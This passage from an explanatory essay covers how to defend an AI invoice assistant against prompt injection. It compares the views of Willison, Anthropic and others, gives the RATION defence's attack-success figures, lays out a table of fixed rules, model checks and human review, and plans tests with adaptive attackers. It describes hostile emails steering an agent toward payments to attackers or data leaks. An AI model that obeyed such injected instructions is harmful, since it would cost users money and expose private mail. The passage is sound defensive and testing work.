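An attacker who knows about a hole of this kind may be able to exploit it every time, but the developer can usually close it completely. Anthropic did so in the first case by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages. Retraining a model against a newly found attack, by contrast, only makes similar attacks less likely to work.

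Willison has given some idea of what would change his mind. He wants independent tests of Anthropic's results. He also predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, and said he would dearly like to be wrong by the end of the year. A year without one would be weak evidence, for the same reason that OWASP's incident count is. Much stronger evidence would be independent attackers adapting to the defence and still failing many thousands of times. Meta's rule applies only until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably. Meta doesn't define "reliably", but for the $10,000 payment it would have to mean fewer than one successful injection in 20,000.

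Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that it protects users better than approval prompts do. This doesn't conflict with Willison's main argument, because Anthropic compared its classifier with distracted people, not with a fixed limit. A good test of Anthropic's claim would be to randomly assign users to auto mode or manual approval. If serious harm were more common in auto mode, the claim would be wrong.

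Some Anthropic staff have gone further, including Thariq Shihipar, who wrote that the company should have called its August article "defeating the lethal trifecta". A single repeatable attack would disprove that claim. The AI Now Institute's case probably qualifies, because code running on the user's machine could normally steal data.

Other researchers object to fixed rules because many tasks need judgement. Du and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Perplexity, argue that an agent often has to change course because of something it finds during a task. A simple rule can't distinguish a legitimate change from one caused by manipulation. The contextual integrity argument supports a similar conclusion, since the same payment can be right or wrong depending on facts the rule leaves out.

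RATION tries to make some of these judgements before the agent reads anything untrusted. A language model turns the user's request into limits, such as the one address the agent may email, and ordinary code enforces them. The code also compares the agent's activity with past tasks of the same type. If the agent makes unusually many tool calls, the code pauses it and prompts it to reconsider. The threshold rises by half after each pause, so a persistent agent can continue.

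RATION cut attack success from 38.7% to 16.5% with GPT-5.4 on DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, without reducing task completion. On the other three, using GPT-4.1, attack success was at most 1.4%. A fixed control would refute the claim that open-ended tasks need a model's judgement only if it preserved task completion and stopped nearly all adaptive attacks. RATION preserved task completion on DTap, but 16.5% of attacks still succeeded, a rate that would be disastrous for irreversible payments.

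### Dividing the invoice assistant's decisions

The three arguments apply to different decisions, so the company can use each where it is strongest. The table shows one possible arrangement. The dollar limits are assumptions, and a real company would set its own.

| Outcome | What decides | How |
|---|---|---|
| Private mail reaches an outsider | Fixed rule | The assistant has no sending tool, and its answers can't load outside images or links |
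| Money goes to an unsaved account | Fixed rule | The payment tool accepts only saved accounts and no free-text message |
| A supplier's account is added or changed | Person | Staff ring a number saved earlier, and the assistant can't edit the list |
| A payment exceeds $500, or unreviewed payments exceed $5,000 in a month | Person | Staff compare the bill with the order and earlier bills |
| A smaller bill from a saved supplier | Model, within those limits | The assistant checks whether the amount and timing make sense |
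| An email looks suspicious | Model | The assistant warns the user and quotes the relevant part |
| A draft reply | Model, then a person | The user reads the draft and sends it |
| Account and phone numbers in an answer | Model, with a fixed label | Software marks any number missing from the company's records as unverified |

The fixed rules cover outcomes that are serious and easy to define. The model handles decisions that depend on meaning, where a mistake would do little harm. People handle rare, high-stakes decisions, and for a new account they have to gather evidence that is outside the email sender's control.

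Even if the model obeyed every hostile email, no more than $5,000 a month could leave without review, and it could go only to suppliers the company already knew. The main drawbacks are the phone calls and the need for someone to send each reply. An attacker might also use up the monthly limit with false bills, so payments over the limit should go to a person for review rather than fail.

The limits also make the model's remaining job easier to test. Suppose a false bill from a saved supplier costs $200 on average, and the company will accept an expected loss of $5,000 a year from 10,000 such attacks. The model can then fail on 0.25% of them. A test of about 1,200 independent attacks, none of which succeed, would support that rate, compared with 60,000 for the unprotected $10,000 payment.

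### Testing the layers together

The company can first test the fixed rules by replacing the acting model with a program that requests whatever an attacker would want. The program should try to add payees, split large payments and reach the bank by other routes. Because it stands in for a model that has failed completely, nobody has to write a successful injection. If money goes to an account that isn't saved, or unreviewed payments exceed the limit, the rules have a gap.

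The next test should put the real model back and use attackers who know the rules. The attackers should be free to choose their own goals, because a test limited to payments to new accounts would miss false bills from known suppliers. Testers should record every harmful call the model issues and whether a later layer blocks it, and let the run continue after a block.

The company should also test the assistant on ordinary work, including paying unusual but genuine bills and reporting real changes of account. It should count completed tasks, delays and requests for review, then repeat the test with each layer removed in turn to find any that interfere with one another. It should test its staff by mixing a few false account changes with genuine ones and checking whether anyone makes the phone call. The false changes should appear at a realistic rate, because people who expect a trick in every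 request will be unusually careful.

David C recommends logging the assistant's inputs, outputs and tool calls once it is in use. An attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed calls can give early warning. The company could also use the logs to replace its guess of 10,000 hostile emails a year with a count, although the count would miss any attack that neither the model nor a rule detected.
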